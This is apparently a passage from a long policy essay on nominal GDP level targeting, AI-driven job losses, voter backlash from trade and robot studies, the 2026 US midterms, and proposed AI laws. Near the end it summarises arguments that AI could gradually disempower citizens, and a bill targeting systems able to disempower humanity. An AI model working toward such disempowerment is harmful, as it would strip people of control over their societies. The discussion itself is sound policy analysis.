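Unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2007, even though manufacturing employment had fallen from about 17.3 million to 13.9 million over the previous seven years. Chinese competition caused only part of that decline. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that this competition reduced employment across the whole economy by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses fell heavily on places that made the same goods as China.

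Autor, Dorn and colleagues (*Importing Political Polarization?*, 2020) examined how those places voted. They divided the United States into commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure to competition from Chinese imports based on the industries it had at the start. They isolated the part of the increase in imports that came from China's growing capacity to export, so as not to count imports that rose only because Americans were buying more. They compared a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

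Between the presidential elections of 2000 and 2008, the Republican vote share rose by about 0.9 percentage points more in the more exposed place. By 2016 the difference was about 1 point. Neither estimate is quite statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

In House elections, however, import competition had no effect on which party won seats until 2008. In 2010 the more exposed district became 11.8 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican, and the effect lasted through 2016. Most of the new Republicans were conservatives who replaced moderate Democrats. In counties where white people were a minority, exposure made the election of a liberal Democrat more likely, again at the expense of moderates.

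That timing supports two readings. A supporter of the rule can point out that the political realignment in Congress came only after spending had collapsed. Nominal GDP grew about 2 percent in 2008 and fell about 2 percent in 2009, far below a 5 percent path. On this reading, workers displaced by imports were coping until the slump eliminated the other jobs they had found. The opposing view is that voters needed years to connect their losses with politics, and that the conservative Tea Party movement, which brought many new Republicans into Congress in 2010, gave them a political outlet. The data can't show which reading is right, because every district went through the slump and nobody can observe the effects of the same imports without it.

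The presidential result slightly favours the second view, since nearly all of the shift that Autor and colleagues found by 2016 had already happened by 2008. But the 2008 election took place seven weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, so even this comparison includes the start of the crisis. Che and colleagues also reported in 2016 that exposed counties moved in the opposite direction, towards the Democrats, in congressional elections over the same period.

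Votes on trade bills changed before election results did. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall's 2015 study, which Autor and colleagues discuss, followed House members through the Congress elected in 2008. Incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely to lose their seats or face a primary challenger, but they voted more often for protectionist trade bills. Members of both parties in safe seats did this, and the effect was about twice as large in competitive seats. So politicians responded to concentrated job losses by trying to restrict their cause, even while national spending was on its path.

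AI may affect different voters. Autor and colleagues think the import shock had a strong political effect because it fell on an identifiable group, often men without degrees in towns built around a few factories. Earlier technological change had reached wealthy cities as well as factory towns. If AI displaces programmers and customer service staff, the losses will be spread over many cities, and perhaps no congressional district will be hit the way North Carolina's furniture towns were hit by Chinese imports. Politicians might find dispersed losses easier to ignore, but graduates vote at higher rates than people without degrees and have more influence over the news.

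### Robots

Industrial robots resemble AI more closely than imports do, because they replace workers without closing the firm. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) tested whether robots helped Donald Trump win in 2016. It estimated each commuting zone's exposure from the growth in robot use between 2011 and 2015 in the industries where its people worked. In a simple comparison, the Republican share of the vote rose 1.3 points more between 2012 and 2016 in a county with high exposure than in one with low exposure, with high and low defined by the same quarters of the distribution as for imports.

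The difference shrinks to about 0.4 points when Frey and colleagues compare only counties in the same state and control for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other factors. It is about 0.9 points with their preferred method, which also predicts each area's exposure from its industries in 1980 so that recent local troubles can't distort the figure. A further check using European robot data is too imprecise to add much once all the controls are included.

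Frey and colleagues then calculated that if exposure to robots had grown by 95 percent less, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency. Her margin in Pennsylvania in this calculation is only 0.01 percent of the vote, and they ask readers to treat the exercise with care. Care is warranted because Trump won each of the three states by less than 1 percent, so almost anything worth a point of the vote can seem to have decided the election. Autor and colleagues, for example, calculated in a related note that halving the Chinese import shock would have flipped the same three states.

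Spending grew steadily over this period, at about the 4 percent that a growth-rate target would have required, but places with more robots still turned towards the candidate who promised the most change. A supporter of the level target would reply that spending was still below its pre-2008 path, so workers were looking for new jobs in a weak economy. That objection is fair for 2012 but weaker for late 2016, when unemployment was below 5 percent.

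Comparing places can also hide effects on individuals, because automation creates winners and losers in the same town. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated each person's exposure to robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They based it on the occupations the person would probably have had before automation, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was adopting robots. A person's current job would be a poor guide, since a welder who had lost his job to a robot and now drove a van would look safe. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation.

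*We Were The Robots*, the 2019 working paper behind the study, adds some evidence on how exposure to automation affects voting. Exposed people thought worse of their economic situation, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. A central bank can improve how people see their economic situation if they have lost work because spending is low. It is less clear that a central bank could do this for people who still have jobs but whose skilled tasks have been taken over by machines.

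Anelli and colleagues present automation as one cause among many. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of trade unions may partly explain why the reaction to automation took a right-wing form. In an interview with Bocconi University, Colantone saw a reason for optimism because import competition destroyed whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and so produce income that governments could redistribute.

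### Early evidence on AI

Evidence about AI is thinner, and some of it points in a different political direction. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports surveys in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States that asked people whether they expected AI to take their job. Among people who value work mainly for community or status, those who expected this more strongly also supported redistribution more. The link was modest, at 0.12 of a standard deviation for the community group. A single survey can't show which came first, and people who already favour redistribution might be more worried about AI.

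The same research casts doubt on whether money is enough to calm people, citing a 2019 study by Jane Gingrich which found that backlash to earlier technological change was not noticeably weaker in generous welfare states than elsewhere. If people also value work for the respect and company it brings, neither a benefit cheque nor a growing economy fully makes up for losing a job.

Public support for restricting automation does not depend on high unemployment either. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, which Frey and colleagues cite, 58 percent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. Unemployment that year was a little over 4 percent. Supporting limits in a survey is easier than changing a vote, so this is weak evidence of a coming revolt, but it does suggest that full employment would not make the issue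 disappear.

### The politics of inflation

Slumps and layoffs hurt some people badly, while inflation annoys nearly everybody. In *Developing a New (Alan) Taylorism for the Remainder of the 21st Century*, the economist Brad DeLong quotes a *Financial Times* interview with Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's interest rate committee. Taylor recalls that when researchers began modelling election results in the 1970s, they found that people strongly disliked inflation and that governing parties tended to lose because of it. He names nominal GDP targeting as one of several systems a country could have chosen to control inflation, and says the choice is political.

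DeLong goes further, arguing that high inflation weakens trust in democracy and that governments need stable prices before they can attempt any ambitious long-term project. He bases this on the 1970s and doesn't estimate how many votes incumbents lose for each point of inflation, so his argument is hard to weigh against the figures for unemployment.

*Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (2024), by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva, uses two surveys of representative samples of Americans. The main reason people gave for disliking inflation was that they believed their pay did not keep up with prices. Many thought employers could afford to raise wages but chose not to, to increase profits. They also thought the pay of the rich rose faster in inflationary times. Few saw any connection between higher inflation and lower unemployment.

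That last finding is a problem for a central bank that accepts some inflation to save jobs. In the first year of automation in Fornaro and Wolf's model, a constant nominal GDP target lets prices rise 1 percent and keeps 1.8 percent more people employed than constant prices would. About 98 of every 100 workers pay higher prices for no benefit they can see, and the other two have no way of knowing that monetary policy saved their jobs. If voters reason as Stantcheva's respondents did, they will blame the central bank for the higher prices and give it no credit for the jobs.

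The risk of backlash is greater when supply falls sharply. In Svensson's example, the central bank would do nothing about 6 percent inflation. Selgin may be right that the bank couldn't bring back the lost output, but it would be hard to persuade people of that when their shopping had just become 6 percent more expensive.

Nominal GDP level targeting does not always mean more inflation than the alternatives. It would have required higher interest rates in 2021, well before the Federal Reserve acted, and again in 2026. In both periods it would have reduced the inflation that voters disliked, though in 2026 it would probably also have raised unemployment, another source of discontent. The rule is also less inflationary than using extra spending to save every job that AI threatens. In the Bank of Canada's model, full employment after automation requires prices to rise 2.6 percent.

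A productivity boom might even make the rule popular. A fixed spending path would give workers modest raises and falling prices, while an inflation target would give them bigger raises and rising prices that leave them with the same purchasing power. If Stantcheva is right that people see rising prices as taking away pay they have earned, they would probably prefer the smaller raises and falling prices.

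But falling prices also create losers, as they did among indebted American farmers in the late nineteenth century. Algan and colleagues cite the economist James Stock, who found more unrest and more votes for populist candidates where farmers' debts had grown most. Today's equivalent would be homeowners or small businesses that borrowed heavily before AI pushed down the price of what they sell.

### Finding another job

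Supporters of the rule can answer that steady spending is supposed to keep other employers hiring, not to save particular jobs. There is good evidence that this matters to people who are laid off. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employer. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the rest of their working lives, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8 percent.

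For a man who earned $50,000, the loss is $70,000 in good times and $140,000 in bad times. Some of that gap may arise because recessions also displace workers whose employers would have struggled anyway, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Halving the loss would be a large benefit, and Algan's findings suggest that it would also reduce the backlash, since votes followed the rise in unemployment. This is why a central bank should not let spending collapse while AI is displacing people.

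Displaced workers still suffer a heavy loss, $70,000, when spending is strong. Most workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports before 2008 lost them while national unemployment was below 6 percent. Autor and colleagues cite evidence that these workers still ended up with lower incomes, and that their areas had more unemployment, more people outside the labour force and more people on government benefits. House prices and tax revenue fell there too. Total spending was growing, but much of the growth was elsewhere, and a laid-off worker who can't sell his house can't easily move to where it is.

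To prevent a backlash, a strong economy also has to offer displaced workers jobs worth moving to. Frey and colleagues point out that twentieth-century automation eliminated the jobs of telephone operators, railway telegraphers and dockers without provoking a revolt, because manufacturing was expanding and most workers could move to better-paid jobs. Since the 1980s, many people who lost routine jobs have gone into low-paid services or stopped working. How much the rule helps depends on which of these periods AI resembles, and total spending does not determine that. If AI lowers the labour share quickly, there may not even be enough jobs at current wages, and the comparison with layoffs in good times would no longer apply.

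Davis and von Wachter's estimate of 1.4 years of lost pay is for workers who lost their jobs when unemployment was low. A central bank can't guarantee low unemployment by keeping nominal GDP on its path, so a fairer estimate for a period of rapid automation would be between 1.4 and 2.8 years, and closer to 1.4 the more wages adjust.

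## How economic discontent affects AI governance

A backlash over jobs matters for the fourth claim only if it damages AI governance, which it could do in four areas. The first is legislators' time, which is limited, so a bill on testing AI models competes with everything else. The second is regulators' staff, who need to understand the technology. The third is companies' promises to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, which in most cases only their reputation makes them keep. The last is agreement between governments, above all the American and Chinese, on limits that neither would accept alone.

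Discontent could also strengthen all four, because legislators seldom impose binding rules on a rich industry until voters are angry with it. Evidence for both possibilities appeared in the United States in 2026, when AI became a political issue even though unemployment was near 4 percent and spending was growing about 6 percent a year.

### The 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, reports that they had 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats with some races undecided, and describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's safety with chatbots. Monetary policy can affect job losses, but not the other two issues.

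In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 percent said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote, while 22 percent named the economy (cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (cited in Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). The results are compatible, because the first poll made people choose a single issue and the second asked them about AI directly. *Was this the AI election?* concludes that AI mostly fed other worries, about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a larger role, attributing the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, but the polls fit the smaller role better.

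Voters were clearer about data centres. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on them in 10 states, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, voted to put a data-centre ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

Low unemployment may have made it easier for towns to reject data centres. A data centre brings construction work and sometimes tax revenue, which are harder to turn down in a town with 10 percent unemployment. Nobody has tested this, but steady spending could plausibly help AI governance this way.

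### Anger as a source of binding rules

Before the election, Congress had done little to restrain AI companies, although some of their leaders were asking for rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that the election changed the outlook even though AI did not decide the result. A large majority has less need to compromise, and Republicans who have just lost badly are more willing to defy President Trump.

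The industry's campaign money also looks less frightening now. Leading the Future, a political group funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Groups that wanted stricter rules did better, but Gage warns that most of the candidates they opposed were Republicans in a Democratic wave year, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved.

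Such a law would need the president's signature. Hashim estimates that with 56 senators, Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

Trump's statements about AI during the autumn were mixed. On 14 September the president called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported that month. Eight days later, at the United Nations, Trump opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, after the defeat, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust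 regulation". That last remark is evidence against Hashim's view that losing makes the president more likely to sign a strong bill.

American financial regulation shows that economic anger can lead to lasting law. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, during the Great Depression, and the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, when unemployment was above 9 percent. Both regulated an industry that voters blamed for their losses. A slump blamed on AI might likewise produce the votes for an AI law. But the financial laws addressed the kind of harm that had just happened, so anger over layoffs would most naturally lead to a law about layoffs. A law about models that help people build weapons would need another source of support.

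A steadier economy might have led to less AI regulation. If the Federal Reserve had kept nominal GDP on a 4 percent growth path, lower inflation might have saved the governing party some seats, leaving a smaller majority for the law that Hashim expects. But the party could have lost other seats because of higher unemployment, so that majority might have been either smaller or larger.

### Competition for attention and expertise

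Fear of job losses had already produced several bills by the time of the election. On 7 August, Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill to respond to possible mass unemployment. The bill would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and spend the money on work such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In September, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill to create a trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI.

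In October, Senate Democrats proposed longer unemployment benefits because they feared AI would cause widespread unemployment, though it had not yet done so. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with 26 weeks at most under the current standard.

These bills could crowd out work on other risks because voters would notice the bills' effects. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that Democrats have two years to pass policies that change how voters feel in their daily lives. A benefit cheque does that, whereas voters would not notice a safety test that stopped a dangerous model from being released.

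So far there is little sign that concern about jobs is crowding out concern about catastrophic risk. Casar introduced the jobs bill in August and a ban on superintelligence in September, so at least one lawmaker is pursuing both. Scandals may draw more of Congress's time away from catastrophic risk than job losses do. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, sort the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised under ten headings, which include chips, data centres, surveillance, and the White House's ties to industry, but not unemployment. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects affordability, civil liberties, alleged corruption and national security to drive the investigations, with AI involved in all of them.

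The government's shortage of AI expertise did not begin with a recession. The US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests advanced models, has changed names twice. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in the institute's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence, and to ask about staffing and budget cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency. Presidents and their appointees can weaken an agency at any level of unemployment. A recession could worsen the shortage by squeezing budgets, and in that case steady growth in total spending would help.

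Closer scrutiny can also discourage companies from promising anything. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. If two companies release the same flawed model, but only one had promised to test it first, the one that made the promise is the easier target for a subpoena. Losing some voluntary promises matters little if a binding law follows, but if the bill fails in the Senate or is vetoed, the public could end up with weaker promises and no law.

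### Bans written in a hurry

Anger can also produce a law that bans the wrong thing. The obvious test case is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

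The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release said today's models could already automate such research. On that description, the bill would ban systems that the leading companies already have. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

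Some people who want AI regulation also criticized the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, supports the agency and sees a case for a temporary pause. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls a permanent ban by one country too broad and warns that authoritarians could exploit the difficulty of measuring what a system can do. He would rather let developers build more capable systems once they can show an independent authority that the systems are under control. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

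These are serious drafting faults, but they are weak evidence that discontent over jobs leads to bad bans. Sanders justified the bill by citing the risks of losing control of AI and of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it out of concern about human extinction. The bill had little chance of passing in that Congress, but the anger behind it will have done some good if it leads to a better second draft. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI.

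Data-centre restrictions are a better example of a popular but blunt tool. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American capacity. Such moratoriums might slow AI development and give regulators time. But they treat a data centre that runs hospital software the same as one that trains a dangerous model, and they do not require anyone to test the software or the model.

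### Protectors and paymasters

Frightened voters may give power to whoever promises to protect them, and the protector may want something in return. An AI company could offer retraining and free services in exchange for lighter rules. The 2026 results suggest that voters would be hard to persuade, since Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. But AI companies' money also supported regulation. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose allied groups backed candidates who favoured binding safety rules. Those rules may be good, but a company that helps elect the people who write them may be able to shape them in its own interest.

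Unions are another possible protector. Leaders of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed Kelly's bill. Unions represent people who have jobs, so they have good reason to demand limits on layoffs. But they don't represent graduates who were never hired, and the early signs of trouble are in entry-level hiring.

Governments can also become dependent on the companies that pay for the protection. A trust fund financed by AI profits, or by a tax on tokens, grows when the industry grows. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 created a similar dependence by giving states yearly payments tied to cigarette sales. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, more than thirty states asked for a smaller bond, because a bankrupt Philip Morris could not pay them. A government that relied on AI companies to fund unemployment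 benefits would have a similar reason to oppose a pause in AI development.

Speeding up AI to fund transfers would add to the existing pressure to race. At the United Nations, Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In an endorsement included in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo argued that the country cannot leave workers behind if it wants to win the global AI competition. She treats help for workers as a way to win the race, and Trump's remark concerns China, not paying for benefits. Nothing in the 2026 record shows a government speeding up AI for this purpose, so for now the danger is a prediction.

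International agreements are the part of AI governance most vulnerable to competition between countries. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, saying that Americans were deeply worried about AI. Public fear of AI makes such a deal easier to defend at home, but job losses could make it harder if voters blamed China for them, as they did after the surge in Chinese imports.

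### Leicht and Ball on preparing early

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *Betting on Humans* that people who want to keep the economy dynamic should prepare their ideas for AI job displacement now, because politicians in a crisis use whatever ideas are ready. They say that nobody knows how AI will affect work, since the early stages of permanent displacement would look much like ordinary industrial change, but that voters will not wait for certainty. If thoughtful politicians offer only slightly better versions of the programmes that failed workers hurt by globalisation, Leicht and Ball expect voters to turn to the "populist fringes", who at least seem to take the problem seriously.

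They warn against automation bans, mandatory reviews before layoffs and job guarantees. These lock companies into their present form, and they cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion showing that strict employment protection discourages innovation and new firms. They would start with measures that do little harm if the fears prove wrong:

- Shift some of the tax burden from payrolls to investment in AI, so that the tax system does not favour a machine over a person.
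- Support training run with local employers who need the skills.
- Give the government's statisticians better tools, and the data that AI companies hold on how customers use their models.

Their boldest idea is a temporary subsidy for junior jobs, which they would prepare now and adopt if the evidence worsened. In its simplest form, an employer could deduct half of a young worker's wage from its taxable income in the first year, and the share would fall by 10 percentage points in each of the next four. The scheme might expire after a decade. The subsidy is meant to keep firms experimenting with beginners while they learn how to use AI, because a generation that misses out on entry-level work may never recover.

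The subsidy may be too small as described. American companies can already deduct wages, so it would have to be an extra deduction. For a worker on $60,000, an extra $30,000 deduction at the 21 percent federal rate saves the employer $6,300 in the first year, about a tenth of the wage, and $18,900 over all five years. That might sway a firm that was undecided about hiring, but it would not persuade one to hire somebody whose work a cheap AI service can do. A start-up without profits would save nothing. Leicht and Ball also want a higher corporate tax rate to pay for all this, which would make the deduction worth more.

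The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a blog's reposting of *Betting on Humans* (2026), welcomes the equal tax treatment and finds the subsidy reasonable, but objects that corporate taxes do a lot of economic damage and that a consumption tax would be more efficient. The deeper disagreement is about how capable AI will become. If it can do nearly everything, Mowshowitz expects that "the jobs will vanish, or they will be rather fully fake". Leicht and Ball answer that the subsidy could then lead to broader redistribution.

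### When states depend less on their citizens' work

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over their societies gradually, without public anger or any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. As machines take over this work, refusal has less effect on the government. Elections may continue, but companies and officials who no longer depend on ordinary people have more freedom to ignore them, and more money to spend on influencing the rules and public opinion.

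In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI's effect on governments to the resource curse. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to build schools, because its income does not depend on its citizens' skills. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the same incentive in rich countries, and companies to automate their most junior jobs first. Norway escaped the curse because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Drago and Laine therefore want democracies to strengthen their institutions before AI arrives in full, and to spread AI that makes individuals more productive.

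Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of U.S. federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. If income moved from workers to companies, Congress would have to tax companies more or spend less. Either way, companies would become more important to the government.

There are good objections to the theory. Retired people do little paid work yet are among the most powerful voters in rich countries, though their pensions depend on governments that can still tax workers. The evidence for the resource curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil and minerals had not generally made countries more authoritarian over the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the damage began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

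Being economically necessary has also not always given workers political influence. Landowners in tsarist Russia depended entirely on serfs but gave them almost no say. Workers gained influence when they could strike, organise and vote, so protecting those rights may matter as much as protecting the labour share. The midterms are somewhat reassuring, because voters defeated many candidates whom the AI industry had paid to support. But nearly all working-age voters still had jobs or could find one, so the election does not show what would happen if a government could do without their labour.

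This argument holds even if spending grows steadily, because citizens' leverage depends on how much of the economy needs their work. In the earlier example of a 4 percent path, the labour share could fall by about 3.5 percent a year without wage cuts or job losses. Over twenty years, that would take it from 60 percent of national income to about 30. The central bank would have hit its target every year, and everyone would still have a job at their original money wage.

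Whether people protested would depend on prices. If output grew only 2 percent a year, a flat wage would buy a third less after twenty years, and people would notice. If output grew 6 percent a year, prices would fall and the same wage would buy nearly half as much again. Most people would feel better off, and few would have a reason to demand a share in the machines or stronger political rights. By the end of the twenty years, a general strike would threaten a much smaller part of the economy than it does today.

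## Adopting the rule and adding fiscal policy

No central bank targets the level of nominal GDP, although two have seriously considered it. Federal Reserve officials discussed the rule in November 2011 and rejected it, partly because they feared that switching would unsettle inflation expectations. In December 2012 Mark Carney, the incoming governor of the Bank of England, suggested that such a target might work better than ordinary promises about interest rates when rates were stuck near zero. The British Treasury considered the idea and kept the 2 percent inflation target.

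The Federal Reserve had another opportunity to adopt the rule in 2025, during its five-yearly review of strategy. Its staff presented ten papers to policymakers between January and June (Federal Reserve, 2025). But a switch to nominal GDP was never likely, because the Fed had said the 2 percent target would not be a focus of the review (Hrung, 2025, *The Federal Reserve’s monetary policy framework*). Beckworth had asked only that officials use the rule as a benchmark and move closer to it.

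The Fed moved further from a level target when Powell (2025), in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, announced a return to flexible inflation targeting and an end to making up for past misses, the feature of the 2020 scheme that most resembled a level target. Officials had designed that scheme for a world of low inflation and interest rates near zero, and within months they faced the highest inflation in 40 years. That inflation was a good reason to drop a promise that applied only to low inflation, but a weaker reason to stop making up for misses altogether, because a two-sided level target would have called for higher interest rates in 2021. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* reports that the Fed took much of the outside advice it received for the review.

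The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) sets a numerical goal for inflation but not for employment, because monetary policy largely determines inflation in the long run, whereas nobody can measure maximum employment directly. The same reasoning would allow a numerical goal for nominal GDP, which monetary policy also largely determines in the long run and which can be measured directly. The next full review of the statement is due around 2030, although officials can amend it every January.

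### Warsh's Fed and the law

Kevin Warsh has shown no public interest in the rule. At the Jackson Hole conference in August, he called 2 percent inflation "a firm, fixed target" (Warsh 2026, *In Our Time*). He also refused to commit the Fed in advance to how it would respond to new data, as a level target would require, and said that the Fed's guidance in 2021 might have slowed its reaction to inflation.

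Some of Warsh's other principles would suit the rule's supporters better. He said that officials observe only activity and have to infer supply, which is Selgin's reason for using spending to guide policy. He also said that the quantity of money matters. In *Kevin Warsh just revealed a huge change for the Fed*, a commentary written with Steve Hanke, Greenwood (2026) expects Warsh to run the Fed very differently from his recent predecessors. More attention to money would bring the Fed closer to Ireland's method, but a central bank can watch money and still target 2 percent inflation.

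The most likely opening for adopting the rule is a review that Warsh started. The Federal Reserve's *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026) records his announcement in June of five task forces, including one on inflation frameworks and another on productivity and jobs. The inflation task force will revisit how the Fed understands and responds to the causes of inflation (Federal Reserve, 2026), which falls short of choosing a new target. The task forces had not yet reported in November, when the French economic research institute OFCE published *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026).

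The Fed could probably adopt the rule without a new law. Section 2A of the Federal Reserve Act, quoted in Hetzel's *Making Federal Reserve Monetary Policy Transparent and Accountable* (2026), requires it to keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run potential to produce, in order to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Beckworth points out that Congress neither defined nor ranked these goals. The Fed chose its 2 percent inflation target itself in 2012, after its chairman, Ben Bernanke, consulted the congressional oversight committees at length, although no law required him to.

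The legal case for the rule would be weakest in an AI boom. If output grew 6 percent a year while the rule held spending growth at 4 percent, officials would have to argue that prices falling 2 percent a year were stable and explain why money was growing more slowly than the economy's potential. A spending path that rose with trend growth would avoid both problems.

### The first day

A level target needs a starting date, and in late 2026 the choice of date would have made a very large difference. The table compares three starting dates for a 4 percent path, using the national accounts. The last column gives the yearly spending growth needed to return the economy to the path within three years.

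| Path starts in | Spending above the path, third quarter of 2026, percent | Growth needed for three years, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | about 15 | about −1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0 | 4 |

Nobody would choose the first row, because with prices rising 3 percent a year it would require output to fall about 4 percent a year. Even if inflation dropped quickly, the slump would be terrible. Starting from the present avoids that but leaves more than five years of high inflation uncorrected, and a level target is supposed to make up for past misses.

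Even with a fresh start, the first year would be difficult, because inflation of 3.8 percent would leave almost no room for output to grow under a 4 percent limit on spending growth. The central bank could phase in the limit, with spending growth of 5.5 percent in the first year, 4.75 in the second and 4 after that. Spending would then stay about 2 percent higher than if it had grown at 4 percent from the start, and prices probably would too. The bank would need to publish this schedule in advance so that the first two years wouldn't look like misses.

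In his Mercatus Center interview with Halperin, Beckworth described a way to begin without formally adopting the rule. Officials would add 2 percent to their estimate of potential growth, compare the sum with actual spending growth, and respond only if the two differed persistently. This would give them practice, but because the check would be private, it wouldn't lead the public to expect spending to catch up after a slump.

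A rule adopted in the middle of an AI slump would have the same problem. In the earlier example of a banking panic with interest rates at zero, the promise to catch up raised first-year spending by about 3 percent. If firms saw only an even chance that the central bank would keep the promise, the gain would be about half as large. Beckworth worries that after years of high inflation people stop trusting a central bank that ignores supply shocks, as has happened in some emerging economies.

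A central bank gains credibility by correcting a miss when doing so is painful. That made 2026, when spending was excessive, a better time to adopt the rule than a slump would be. The first correction would have meant higher interest rates with unemployment at 4 percent, and firms that saw the Fed do this would have had more reason to believe a later promise of extra spending.

### Whether politicians could exploit the change

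The Washington Examiner's *'We have work to do'* noted in August that President Trump wanted lower interest rates than Warsh's position on inflation implied. Adopting a new target gives a president a chance to ask for a looser one. Beckworth calculates that raising the inflation target from 2 to 4 percent would leave prices more than 20 percent higher after ten years. Voters can see what such a change means, but with a nominal GDP path, a president could get the same result less visibly by insisting on an optimistic growth forecast.

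Suppose the White House argues that AI will raise real growth to 4 percent, and the Fed sets a 6 percent path to keep inflation at 2 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent, inflation will be 4 percent, and after five years prices will be about 10 percent higher than planned. The government would repay its older bonds in dollars worth less than planned, without anyone having announced a higher inflation target. The Fed could lower the path once the mistake was obvious, but that would cause a sharp slowdown, perhaps in an election year.

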